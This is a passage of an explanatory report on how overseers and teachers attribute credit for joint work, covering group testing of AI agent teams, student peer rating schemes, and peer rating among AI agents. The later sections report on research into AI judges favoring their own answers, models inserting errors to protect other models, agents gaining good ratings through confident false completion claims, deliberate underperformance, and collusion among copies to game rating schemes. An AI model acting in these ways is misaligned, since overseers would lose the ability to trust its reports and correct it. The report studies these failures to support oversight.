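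The method is unreliable when the fault is intermittent. If the faulty agent ruins only half of its jobs, and each of the eight is equally likely to be the faulty one, the three runs identify it 42% of the time. The overseer could repeat each run five times, for a total of 15 runs, and count it as failed if any attempt fails. That raises the identification rate to 95%, as long as nothing else causes failures. But if teams without the faulty agent also fail 5% of the time, five attempts by such a team will include at least one failure 23% of the time, and the overseer will often blame an innocent agent.

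Repeating the runs does not help if the fault depends on which agents work together. Suppose agent 3 writes dates with the day first and agent 6 reads them with the month first. Both work well with everybody else. They are never on the same team in the three runs, so every run succeeds, and the overseer blames agent 1. One more run, with every agent except agent 1, can catch this mistake. The other seven would succeed if agent 1 were the problem, but they fail because agents 3 and 6 are both on the team.

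Researchers have rarely used group testing on teams of language-model agents. To find a faulty agent, they usually examine the record of a failed run instead. AgentLocate, the method in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), searches that record for the responsible agent and the earliest decisive step. This approach doesn't require several runs, but it does require access to much more than the joint output.

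### Rating AI agents from team results

Little research rates language models from the results of changing teams, and the closest examples come from games. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models play 31,472 games of Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the other six try to find them and vote them out. The players on each side win or lose together. A model's raw win rate depends partly on which roles it draws, so the researchers used a statistical method to estimate what each model contributes in each role.

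Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest ratings and helped their side in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning made their side less likely to win when they played the seer, a role with private information. An overall rating would have hidden this weakness. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues still consider it an open question how to convert team results fairly into ratings of individual models. They also warn that comparisons over time become harder as new models replace old ones, because too few games may link the two groups.

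*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition that rated 944 submitted agents with TrueSkill. This system treats a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances and revises their ratings after each game according to how surprising the result was. In the final stage, half of the games of Secret Mafia, which resembles Werewolf, contained an invalid move or a similar error. Agents could therefore rise in the ranking through other players' errors rather than by playing well. A crash in a working team could distort ratings similarly, by lowering the scores of every agent in the run.

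A more controlled method is to keep the rest of the team fixed and replace one member. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way on 240 tasks. In each task, a teammate with scripted lines caused a problem, for instance by holding back an important fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. To separate teamwork from ability, the researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts. Scores still differed by up to 11 points out of 100 between models of almost equal general capability.

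The results also suggest that an agent's contribution depends on what its teammates do. When a teammate pressed for a selfish deal, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 53, the highest of all 18 models, although refusing to give in was enough on its own to earn half marks. Nemotron scored zero when the team needed somebody to act without being asked. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model overall, scored 30 and 73 in the same two situations. So which of the two models helps a team more may depend on the other members. Wu and colleagues could measure this because they controlled the teammates and had AI judges read the tested model's messages to select the next scripted line. An overseer who sees only joint outputs could not run the same test.

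### What copying makes easier

AI agents suit these methods better than people do in some respects. Weidmann and Deming had to prepare five versions of each problem so that no participant would see the same one twice. An overseer can restart agents with no memory of earlier attempts and give every team the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.

The overseer can also try every possible team, which for ten agents in teams of three means 120 teams. If contributions add up and a team's score typically varies by 10 points from run to run, running each team once gives the difference between any two agents with a typical error of about 2.7 points. This uses runs efficiently because each one helps to rate three agents. However, the ratings are averages, so the overseer cannot use them to tell who invented the statistic in today's report. The overseer also cannot tell from a low rating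 whether an agent is holding back effort or lacks ability.

A developer can update an agent's model overnight, whereas a person who joins four teams in a month stays much the same throughout. After an update, the overseer should treat the agent as a new member and needs new runs to link it to the others.

Copies can also share faults. If all ten agents run on the same weights and misread the same kind of table, every team loses the same number of points. Recombining the agents cannot reveal the fault, because the estimates come from differences between teams. Partly shared faults are also a problem, because a second checker adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) accounts for shared errors when selecting teams of models, but it calculates them from each model's own answers, which the joint output does not contain.

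An agent may also behave differently in a test team than in its usual one. Fable 5, for example, was much more willing to help in Malenfant's warning game when its partner was certain to do its part. Testing agents with reliable partners could therefore overestimate how much they would help in ordinary work. It is safer to test an agent with the partners and tasks it will actually have.

If the agents belong to competing companies, the companies may try to manipulate the ratings. In the example with A, B and C, each point that A deliberately loses when working with B lowers A's and B's ratings by half a point each and raises C's by half a point. A company that owned both A and C could therefore push B down the ranking without reducing its own agents' combined rating. An overseer who sees only the scores could not distinguish this from B being a poor partner for A. Testing all three together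 would help the overseer only if A behaved honestly in that team, because the score would then be higher than the ratings predict.

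## Peer rating and individual marks in student teams

A teacher marking a group project usually has one team and one report, so the teacher cannot compare scores across many runs with different teams. Unlike the teacher, the students have watched each other work, so many teachers ask them to rate one another and use the ratings to turn the group's mark into individual marks. Peer rating requires only the joint output and a completed form from each student, but the students who give the ratings are also the ones whose marks depend on them.

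### Turning one mark into several

Many courses calculate peer ratings with WebPA, a free program developed at Loughborough University. Each student scores every member of the group, including themselves, on a scale such as 0 to 5. WebPA divides each score by the total the rater gave. In an example from Edinburgh Napier University's *WebPA Calculations*, a student awards 4, 5 and 3, a total of 12, so the shares are 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. Each rater's shares add up to 1, so a generous rater has no more influence than a strict one. A student's WebPA score is the sum of the shares they receive.

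Suppose Ana gives those scores to herself, Ben and Chloe, and the other two also fill in the form.

| Scores given to Ana, Ben and Chloe | Ana's share | Ben's share | Chloe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gives 4, 5, 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Ben gives 4, 4, 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chloe gives 3, 4, 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| WebPA score | 1.03 | 1.22 | 0.75 |

The WebPA scores always average 1. If the group's mark is 60 and the teacher multiplies all of it by the scores, Ana gets 62, Ben 73 and Chloe 45. The teacher can also scale only part of the mark. If everyone keeps 30 of the 60 and the scores multiply the other 30, the marks become 61, 66.5 and 52.5. When the form has several questions, WebPA averages each student's scores across them.

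A student's mark depends heavily on how much of the group mark the teacher scales by peer score. For one question in a business module at Edinburgh Napier University, the highest and lowest scores in a group of four were 1.47 and 0.59. With a group mark of 50, those two students would get 74 and 30 if the teacher scaled the whole mark, and 62 and 40 if the teacher scaled half of it. Loddington's *Effective Practice using WebPA* collects 14 case studies from Loughborough tutors. Eleven scaled half of the mark or less, and the other three scaled all of it.

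Other schemes also use ratings to adjust the team's mark for each student. Mark (2021), in *Creating an Evaluation Factor Group Work Assessment*, gives a student's self-rating as much weight as all the teammates' ratings together. In one real group, this turned a shared 86% into individual marks of 81% to 90%. In *Using continuous peer evaluation in team-based engineering capstone projects* (2020), students rate one another every week, and the ratings produce a participation factor that scales the team's grade.

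### Rating specific behaviour

A 4 for "contribution" may mean different things to different raters. Ohland, Loughry and colleagues (2012), in *The Comprehensive Assessment of Team Member Effectiveness*, tried to reduce this problem with a system called CATME. Students rate themselves and each teammate from 1 to 5 in five areas: how much work they do, how they treat their teammates, whether they help keep the project on course, how high a standard they set, and whether they know enough to do the job. For each area, the form describes behaviour that deserves a 1, a 3 or a 5. A 3 means satisfactory work, and a 5 means work well beyond what the team required.

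An earlier version had 33 statements, so a student in a team of four had to make 132 ratings, compared with 20 in the new version. Students can first practise by rating four fictitious teammates and comparing their ratings with those of experts.

To adjust marks, CATME divides each student's average rating by the team's average. A student with 4.4 in a team that averages 4.0 gets a factor of 1.1. The program calculates this factor with and without the self-rating. It also alerts the teacher to seven unusual patterns, such as a team that has split into cliques, or a student who gives themselves a high rating and everyone else a low one.

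### When honest ratings don't pay

That last pattern is a predictable response to the WebPA rules. Suppose Chloe changes her scores to 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 5 for herself. Her WebPA score rises from 0.75 to 1.16. With a group mark of 60, she gets 70 instead of 45, while Ben drops to 58 and Ana to 53. A teacher might notice such a blatant exaggeration, but smaller ones also raise a student's mark. Duzhin (2023), in *Learning in Teams*, shows that whenever self-ratings count in this way, students gain by overstating their own contribution, whatever their teammates report.

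The usual remedy is to let students rate only their teammates. In a team of three, each student divides 3 points between the other two, and a student's result is the points they receive divided by three. Nobody can raise their own mark by lying, but the results can be wrong even when everyone rates honestly.

Suppose Ana did half of the work, and Ben and Chloe did a quarter each. If 1 stands for an equal share, their true contributions are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Ana gives her teammates 1.5 points each. Ben correctly thinks Ana did twice as much as Chloe, so he gives Ana 2 points and Chloe 1. Chloe likewise gives Ana 2 and Ben 1.

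- Ana: (2 + 2) / 3 = 1.33
- Ben: (1.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83
- Chloe: (1.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.83

Ana loses out because all of her points go to people who did less than she did. If Ben had done Chloe's work as well as his own, the true contributions would have been 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Ana would then have received 3 points from Ben and 1.5 from Chloe, giving her a result of 1.5. Her mark therefore depends on how her teammates split the rest of the work. This also gives strong students a reason to leave a weak teammate with nothing to do, a practice Duzhin says is common in real classrooms.

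### Comparing students two at a time

Duzhin proposes a repair for teams of five or more. To compare Ana with Ben, the teacher ignores what both of them reported and looks at the other members' ratings. For each of these raters, the teacher calculates

Ana's share of the pair = rating for Ana / (rating for Ana + rating for Ben)

and then takes the median, or middle value. Suppose Ana did three times as much as Ben, so that her true share is 0.75. In a team of five there are three other raters. If two are honest and one is a friend of Ben's who reports 0.25, the median is still 0.75. In a team of four there are only two other raters, and the median of 0.75 and 0.25 is 0.5, so a single dishonest rater can change the result.

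The teacher repeats this for every pair and combines the answers into one estimate for each student. If everyone is honest, the estimates equal the true contributions. If only one student is dishonest, that student's report has no effect.

A student whose report has no effect has no reason to lie, but also no reason to take the form seriously. Duzhin therefore reserves a small part of the grade, 5% in his own courses, for agreement with the final estimates:

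individual factor = 0.95 × estimated contribution + 0.05 × agreement

Agreement is 1 for a report that matches the estimates exactly and falls toward 0 as the report's average error grows. If the others report honestly, reporting honestly is now strictly the best choice.

The proof assumes that students do not collude. According to Duzhin, a team needs at least seven members to be safe from two colluding raters and at least nine to be safe from three, but his own teams had five or six. He argues that colluding is still risky, because two friends who overrate each other lose some of their credit for agreement and cannot be sure of gaining anything. He also finds that classmates usually notice and report such pacts.

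A pact among the whole team is harder to deal with, because any set of reports that agree with one another is as stable as the truth. If five students agree to call their contributions equal, each gets a factor of 1, and the one who did most of the work would lose credit by objecting alone. The method rewards agreement, so the teacher relies on the truth being the easiest thing for students to agree on.

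### Dividing a pot without judging oneself

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which partners divide a sum of money according to their opinions of one another. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) look for a rule that meets three conditions. A partner's report must not affect their own share. If all the reports are consistent with a single division, the rule must choose it. The shares must add up to the whole amount. Dividing points among teammates fails the second condition, as Ana's case shows.

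No rule meets all three conditions in a team of three. The reason is that each pair of members has only one other person to compare them. Ben compares Ana with Chloe, and Chloe compares Ana with Ben. Together, these two reports imply a complete division, and Ana could always give a report that agrees with it. Since Ana's report must not affect her share, she has to get what Ben's and Chloe's reports imply, whatever she reports herself:

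Ana's share = 1 / (1 + Chloe's work relative to Ana's, according to Ben + Ben's work relative to Ana's, according to Chloe)

The same reasoning determines the other two shares. If everyone is honest about the contributions of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, Ana gets 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 50% of the pot, and Ben and Chloe get 25% each. If Ana instead claims that Ben did three times as much as Chloe, her own share stays at 50%, Ben's rises to 30% and Chloe's falls to 16.7%, which leaves 3.3% of the pot. Giving this remainder to any of the three would make that person's share depend on their own report, so nobody can receive it.

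A team of four or more can keep the leftovers. The rule splits the pot into as many equal parts as there are members, and each member acts as the outsider for one part. The rule sets the others' shares of that part without using the outsider's opinion, and the outsider gets what is left. When everyone agrees, the remainder equals the outsider's fair share. When they disagree, the outsider may get more or less, but cannot influence the amount. This fails with three members because, without the outsider's opinion, nobody is left to compare the other two.

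The requirement to pay out the whole pot is the same budget constraint that causes the problem in Holmström's theorem, but teachers don't face it because they can freely withhold marks. A teacher could therefore use the three-person rule and accept slightly lower marks when students disagree, although almost the whole pot can disappear if they disagree wildly. Impartial rules also don't stop students from favoring their friends. A student can still raise a friend's share by lowering a third person's, without losing any of their own.

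### Whether rating makes students work

Students tend to loaf less when someone can evaluate their individual work, so peer rating should reduce free-riding. The clearest support comes from *Team Health and Project Quality Are Improved When Peer Evaluation Scores Affect Grades* (O'Neill, Boyce and McLarnon, 2020), which compared three successive classes of an introductory psychology course, with 873 students in 162 teams. Students in all three classes rated their teammates at the end of the project. In the first and third classes, the ratings were only feedback. In the second, students knew from the start that the ratings they received would decide 4% of their course grade.

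When the ratings counted, students rated one another's teamwork higher, described their teams as healthier and earned higher grades on their projects. The higher ratings alone would be weak evidence, because students may have become more generous once grades were at stake, but they could not inflate the project grades this way. Different students took the course each year, though the third class makes it less likely that the second was just unusually good.

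Frequent peer rating may have drawbacks. In *The impact of peer evaluation on team effort, productivity, motivation and performance*, Tavoletti, Stephens and Dong (2019) studied 5,852 students from 130 countries who worked online in 895 international teams. In some teams, members rated one another and received feedback every week for eight weeks, while the other teams received no feedback. The rated teams reported more effort but less motivation and lower productivity, and their work was not clearly better.

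In X-Culture, an international business competition, students work online in teams of six for ten weeks and rate their teammates weekly from 1 to 5 (Griffin, *Peer assessment in motivating student team-based activities*). The ratings make up 20% of the competition score, and a student rated below 2.0 two weeks in a row is expelled and scores zero. Only 1.6% of students were expelled. Román-Calderón, Robledo-Ardila and Velez-Calle (2021) found in *Global virtual teams in education* that X-Culture students whose ratings fell more sharply increased their effort more steeply.

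That is what one would expect if low ratings motivate people to work harder, but the study tracked changes in ratings and effort without comparing rated students with unrated ones. Students who had been doing little also had the most room to improve, and might have worked harder anyway as the deadline approached. *The Use of Peer Review in Student Teams* (Andrade, Kakegawa and Johnson, 2020) found no improvement in ratings over the semester in an ordinary course.

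Peer rating probably gets some students to work harder when it affects their grades. There is less evidence that it improves the joint output, and most of it comes from the psychology course.

### How much the ratings reveal

If ratings reflect what a student did, teammates should largely agree about that student. Martin and Locke (2022), in *What Do Peer Evaluations Represent?*, analysed 688 ratings from 130 biomedical engineering students. On average, 32% of the variation came from consistent differences between the people rated, and 20% came from some raters being more generous than others. Neither explained the remaining half, which could include careless answers and personal likes and dislikes. In three earlier studies, differences between the people rated accounted for only 22% to 28% of the variation.

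A single rating is therefore poor evidence, but an average can be useful. If the other 68% were unrelated between raters, averaging five ratings would raise the 32% share to about 70%. WebPA's normalisation also removes differences in how generous raters are. Neither method corrects a mistake the whole team shares, such as overrating a likeable student who did very little.

Ratings do agree to some extent with other measures. Ohland and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between 98 students' CATME ratings and their course grades, after removing the points that the ratings directly influenced. The correlation was 0.27 for the first round of ratings and 0.54 for the second, perhaps because the students had seen more of each other's work by then. A course grade also reflects individual ability, so it is a rough check on how much someone contributed to a team. In another group of students,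 the ratings were a much better predictor of whether teammates wanted to work with someone again than of whether they liked that person, which suggests that ratings measure more than popularity.

*Beyond the Grade* (Randazzo-Davis, Nelson and Nelson, 2025) compared peer ratings with instructors' assessments of 445 X-Culture teams. Peer ratings of communication, work ethic and technical competence predicted team performance well, but ratings of effort and leadership were less useful predictors. Peer ratings were consistently higher than instructors' ratings. Because the outcome was team performance, the results cannot show whether students correctly identified the best member of a team.

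### Top marks for everyone

Students are often reluctant to criticise one another. Duzhin finds that when they mark teammates in absolute terms, such as out of 10, almost all award the maximum to protect their friends' grades. Even on the CATME form, where 3 means satisfactory, the average rating was about 4.2. Ohland and colleagues also describe earlier research on retaliation. Students who received poor ratings liked their teammates less and rated them lower the next time, even though they had seen only averages and could not tell who had criticised them.

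Students who must divide a fixed number of points can't give everyone top marks, but they can still divide the points equally. In 13% of the 220 teams in Duzhin's courses, every student rated everyone the same. In the other teams, 13% of the students did so. Some of these students may have been right that everyone contributed equally, but their ratings can't be distinguished from those of friends who had agreed not to compete.

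Duzhin estimates that about 73% of his students rated honestly. He reasons that two honest raters should rank their teammates in nearly the same order, and 54% of the pairs he could compare did so. If a fraction q of students is honest, both raters are honest in a fraction q² of pairs, so q is the square root of 0.54, or about 0.73. But this method treats agreement as a sign of honesty, and students who settle on their ratings together also agree.

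Stonewall, Dorneich and Rongerude (2024), in *Evaluation of Bias in Peer Assessment in Higher Education*, asked 342 students how bias might affect the ratings they received. The most common answers were friendship, attempts to game the system, and personality. Letting students choose their own groups probably makes bias worse. According to Loddington, students prefer to choose, but loyalty to friends can influence the scores. Final-year students who have used WebPA several times are also more likely to try to manipulate it.

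### Conflicting evidence on bias

Studies disagree about whether women are rated unfairly, and about whether they are rated higher or lower than men. Wang and Ranjbar (2026), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Peer Evaluation within First-Year Engineering Teams*, studied 2,963 students in the 2023 and 2024 classes. The students rated their teammates' behaviour from 1 to 5 and also divided a pool of 25 points per member. Women and men received almost the same behaviour ratings and, overall, almost the same average points. But in teams where men were the majority, women in the 2024 class received an average of 27.72 points and men 24.89. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The gap was almost identical in 2023, but it was not statistically significant, and there were only 18 women in such teams. The gap disappeared in teams with as many women as men.

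Stonewall and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They analysed 22,510 ratings of 3,885 students in 115 classes at one university, where students typically had 10 points per teammate to divide. Women received 9.8 points on average and men 10.1, although the women had higher grades. White students received 10.1, students of colour 9.7 and international students 9.5. The statistical tests treated all 22,510 ratings as independent, even though many concerned the same student, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

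These differences can change a student's mark considerably. If a teacher scaled a group mark of 60 by these points, the women in Wang and Ranjbar's male-majority teams would finish about 7 marks ahead of the men. In Stonewall and colleagues' data, women would be about 2 marks behind men, and international students almost 4 marks behind white students.

*WIP: Identity-Based Bias in Undergraduate Peer Assessment* (Jeffrey, Fowler and Mills, 2022), a preliminary study of 1,789 students, adds to the conflicting evidence. Students rated teammates of a different gender slightly lower, but teammates of a different race or ethnicity slightly higher.

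None of these studies independently measured what each student contributed, so a gap in ratings could reflect bias or a real difference in work. For example, the women in male-majority teams may have done more than their teammates. Equal ratings could also hide bias if one group worked harder to get them. Course grades are a poor substitute for a measure of contribution, because a student with excellent grades can still neglect a group project.

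*Nationality biases in peer evaluations* (Tavoletti, 2022) comes closer to separating the two by comparing ratings with measured skills. In international online teams, the prestige and economic development of a student's home country predicted their ratings better than their English, technical ability or cultural intelligence did. Skills are not the same as contributions, but it is hard to think of a fair reason why a country's prestige should matter more. Time together may reduce this effect. In *The Impact of Surface and Deep-Level Attributes on Peer Evaluations* (Tavoletti, 2022), age, gender and country reputation mattered more in early ratings, while intelligence and language skills began to matter later. A teacher who uses weekly ratings might therefore give the first few less weight.

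Wang and Ranjbar recommend rating teammates' behaviour over dividing points among them, because the gender gap appeared only in the points. But behaviour ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for fair or unfair differences.

### Evidence besides classmates' opinions

A teacher who distrusts peer ratings needs other evidence beyond the joint output. The simplest method is to have each student submit something of their own that the teacher can mark directly, such as a signed section of the report or a short essay about the project. However, this gives little credit for work that improves other people's sections, such as planning, editing and checking.

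Work logs record activity as it happens. A shared document's editing history can show that a student did nothing until the night before the deadline. It is less useful for comparing students who all did something, because someone who rewrites one paragraph forty times leaves a longer record than someone who solves the main problem on paper. Students who write their own logs have the same reason to exaggerate as when they rate themselves.

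Oral answers are harder to fake. A student who cannot explain the report's main calculation probably did not do it, although a good answer may only mean that the student read the report carefully. But questioning each of the 253 students in Duzhin's largest course for ten minutes would take about 42 hours. Asking each student about one randomly chosen topic saves time but, as Duzhin points out, makes the mark depend partly on luck.

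As a compromise, Duzhin makes students explain their ratings in writing. He scores the explanations and gives better-explained ratings more weight. An explanation earns 5 points for describing what the teammate contributed, 3 for naming strengths and 2 for suggesting improvements. This discourages careless ratings, but a detailed, well-written lie would also earn all 10 points.

Teachers can also design the task so that the group needs every member. In the jigsaw method, which the psychologist Elliot Aronson introduced in the 1970s, each student studies a different part of the material and teaches it to the others. In a group project, each student might analyse a different data set, and the final report would have to combine the analyses. If one is missing, a teacher who knows who was assigned it can identify the person responsible from the report alone. This doesn't work if a teammate quietly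 does the missing part, which is most likely when everyone's mark depends on it.

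## Peer rating among AI agents

Students' ratings of one another are informative because the students saw each other work, make different mistakes, and have marks that depend on the result. AI agents can also rate one another, which takes only a few extra model calls. But they may be copies of one model that miss the same errors, they often see only the messages the others send, and an agent that shuts down after one run gains nothing by rating fairly.

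### Twelve models that rated one another

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write 35 questions each, answer all 420, and rate every answer from 1 to 10. A model's peer score was its average rating from the other eleven. To test whether peer scores reflect correctness, the researchers repeated the procedure on two existing tests with known answers. The correlation between peer score and accuracy was 0.90 on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 0.87 on a set of school mathematics problems. The models' ratings of their own answers correlated less well with accuracy on TruthfulQA (0.54), which is a good reason to leave self-ratings out.

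These figures compare averages over hundreds of questions. Peer ratings were less reliable for single answers, where their correlation with a person's marks was 0.52 across 540 answers. An overseer can rely on averages when choosing a model for future teams, but when trying to find out which agent did badly on a particular task, the overseer has only a few ratings of one piece of work.

Margalit and colleagues also varied what the raters saw. Revealing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. When the answers came in a fixed order, the first answer scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random, but the same model always came first, so the effect may be partly specific to that model. Some raters were much stricter than others, but correcting for this hardly changed the ranking, because every model rated all the others. Strictness would matter much more in a small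 team where only a strict writer rates the checker.

### Ten raters with the same blind spots

Agreement among raters is strong evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. If n raters are equally reliable and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as this number of independent raters:

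n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten judges, that is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 4.6, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Copies that always make the same mistakes have a correlation of 1, so any number of them is equivalent to one rater.

Mixing models from different developers only partly prevents shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges and did not do meaningfully better than its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. Upgrading every agent may therefore make the raters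 more accurate but less independent.

As with students' ratings, averaging cannot correct a mistake that every rater makes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find such mistakes. In a few runs, the overseer of the three-agent team could tell the researcher to stop after one search and see whether the other two agents rate it lower.

### What the rater sees

A student usually notices when a teammate misses every meeting, but the writer in the three-agent team may not notice that the researcher stopped after one search, because it receives the researcher's notes but not the tool log. Even when AI judges have the evidence, they may neglect it. *OSReward* (2026), a test of models that judge computer-using agents, found that the main fault in every family of judges was accepting unfinished tasks as successes. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's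 own account than on the screenshots. An agent could therefore earn a good rating by ending its work with a confident claim that the task was complete.

Showing raters more of the team's discussion can also distort their ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate an answer on its own, and then again alongside the views of six named people. Since the answer had not changed, any systematic shift in the ratings came from the model. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to rate answers higher when all six people were right and lower when all six were wrong. Four other models, including GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and one hardly changed. Averaging the ratings across the six models would hide most of these shifts.

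The judges also disagreed a lot before seeing anyone else's views. Agreement among the four open-weight judges was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On average, they rated correct answers 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. When Guerra and colleagues gave them the correct answer, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60. Much of the difficulty was therefore that the judges did not know the answer, which more careful rating would not fix.

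The six people in this experiment were simulated, and most of the judges were small models, so stronger agents in a real team may behave differently. Still, an overseer can easily collect one rating before an agent reads its colleagues' opinions and another afterwards, and treat a large gap between the two as a warning that those opinions swayed the agent.

### Favoring their own work and protecting others

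Models tend to favor their own work even when they have no stake in the rating. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them. The average difference was 1.22 places, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was almost three. Showing the names made the effect slightly smaller, so hiding them does little to prevent this bias.

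A model may rate its own answer highly because it ranks all answers by the same beliefs that led it to recommend a certain treatment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four earlier studies, using as a control judgments that did not involve the judge's own answers. The judge's uncertainty explained an average of 90% of the self-preference measured in those studies. Ansari and colleagues used a different comparison, so that percentage does not apply to their result. Still, the finding suggests that an overseer should consider shared beliefs as the explanation for a high self-rating before suspecting favoritism.

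If every agent on a team runs on the same model, leaving out self-ratings does not remove this bias, because each agent still rates work by its own model. The bias may do little harm if it raises every score equally. But if two agents run on one model and the third on another, the third may get lower ratings for equally good work. Ansari and colleagues found about the same preference when they compared whole families of models, although their family average includes each model's preference for its own answers.

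Models may also inflate other models' scores. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes act to protect another model, including by putting errors into their work, and do so more for models that have cooperated well. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs a replication and deep dive*, found the same general pattern, and models protected human colleagues about as much. In *Context Over Content* (2026), telling AI judges that their verdicts would have consequences left the verdicts unchanged or made them more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons. An overseer who gives raters a reason to take the form seriously may therefore make them more generous.

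### Rating an answer or a contribution

Most of these studies tested whether models can grade a finished answer. In *Agents-as-Peers*, each model answered alone, so there was no credit for a joint output to divide. Rating a teammate requires judging how much its work improved the result. As Jiang and colleagues point out, that contribution depends on where an agent's content appears and how the other agents use it. A set of notes might deserve 9 out of 10 even though the writer ignored it, while a checker's one-line warning that kept a serious error out of the report may look trivial.

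The order of work makes peer rating harder. Students in a group project usually all stay until the end, but the researcher may finish before the checker starts. To rate the checker, the researcher would have to read the later messages, and it would have no more information about them than an outside judge. The writer is better able to rate the researcher because it can identify which of the researcher's notes it used.

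*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to testing contributions. Pairs of agents played a game in which a round could end in a harvest or a capture, and each agent stated its own share of the credit or blame. In human pairs, the member in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for harvests but accepted only 30% of the blame for captures. AI agents in that position claimed 43% of both. They did not share the human bias, but they chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds. Answering "half" so often gives an overseer little information about who contributed what, as with the students who rated everyone the same.

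### Adding peer scores to a checked result

An overseer who does not trust peer ratings can limit how much they count. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this in a training method called SEPO, which they present alongside CCPO, a method based on removing an agent. A thinker writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem, and a solver reads it and gives the final answer. A program checks the answer and sets the result R to +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Both agents then rate themselves and each other on a fixed scale, and SEPO calculates for each agent:

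- score = η × self-rating + (1 − η) × partner's rating
- weight = own score / sum of both scores
- bonus = weight − average weight over several attempts at the same problem
- reward = R + 0.2 × bonus if the answer is right, or R − 0.2 × bonus if it is wrong

The number η sets how much self-ratings count. Suppose it is 0.5. The thinker rates itself 3 and the solver 2, while the solver rates itself 4 and the thinker 1. The thinker's score is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the solver's is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If each agent's weight averages 0.5 over all the attempts, a right answer earns the thinker 0.98 and the solver 1.02, and a wrong answer earns them −0.98 and −1.02. The ratings change a reward by at most 0.2, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

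Using the same weight for credit and blame discourages simple boasting. An agent that claims a bigger share in every attempt gains almost nothing, because SEPO subtracts the average. But an agent can still gain by claiming more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong, which rewards guessing correctly whether the answer is right, not reporting honestly who did the work.

The limit of 0.2 is also weaker than it looks. Training methods of this type usually rescale the rewards within each group of attempts at a problem. If every attempt in a group succeeds, only the ratings distinguish their rewards, and rescaling can turn a difference of 0.02 into a full-sized training signal.

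Li and colleagues compared SEPO with a shared reward, which gives both agents the plain result. Across 15 combinations of models and tests, accuracy was higher with SEPO in six, the same in six and lower in three. The average gain was about 0.2 percentage points. The largest gain (10 points) and the largest loss (7.5) both came from a test on which one question appears to be worth 2.5 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the results are compatible with the ratings having no effect. They judged SEPO by the accuracy of the final answers and did not test whether the ratings matched each agent's contribution.

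With only two agents, no rule can compare independent raters, because only the solver can give a second opinion on the thinker, and the solver's own weight rises when it rates the thinker lower. The impartial rules for dividing a pot among students avoid this by asking a third person to compare each pair. SEPO instead relies on the program that checks the answer, but most reports have no such program.

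### Paying for agreement beyond chance

When nobody can check the answer, the overseer can still compare the raters' reports. Rewarding plain agreement doesn't work, because raters who always say "good" agree every time. Peer prediction, which economists proposed in 2005, rewards a report only if it helps to predict what another rater will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this version:

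payment to A = log(chance of B's report, given A's report) − log(chance of B's report)

A third model, called the expert, estimates both chances.

Suppose A and B separately judge whether a colleague's work was careful. The work is careful half of the time, and each judge is right 90% of the time, so they agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. With logarithms to base 2, A scores log(0.82/0.5) = 0.71 when they agree and log(0.18/0.5) = −1.47 when they don't, or 0.32 on average. If A always says "careful" without checking the work, B agrees only half of the time, and A's average score falls to −0.38.

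Qiu and colleagues prove that if all participants start with the same expectations, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their expectations differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when the group is large and varied. They applied peer prediction to models' answers, not to ratings of teammates. After training a model to give deceptive answers, they retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. The scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge.

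The payment depends on agreement, regardless of what the raters agree about. A and B may be copies that always reach the same verdict, right or wrong, and the expert may have learned this. They can also coordinate, for example by calling every long message careful and every short one careless.

| How A and B report | Agreement | A's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge independently and are right 90% of the time | 82% | 0.32 |
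| A always says "careful", B judges honestly | 50% | −0.38 |
| Copies with the same verdict every time | 100% | 1 |
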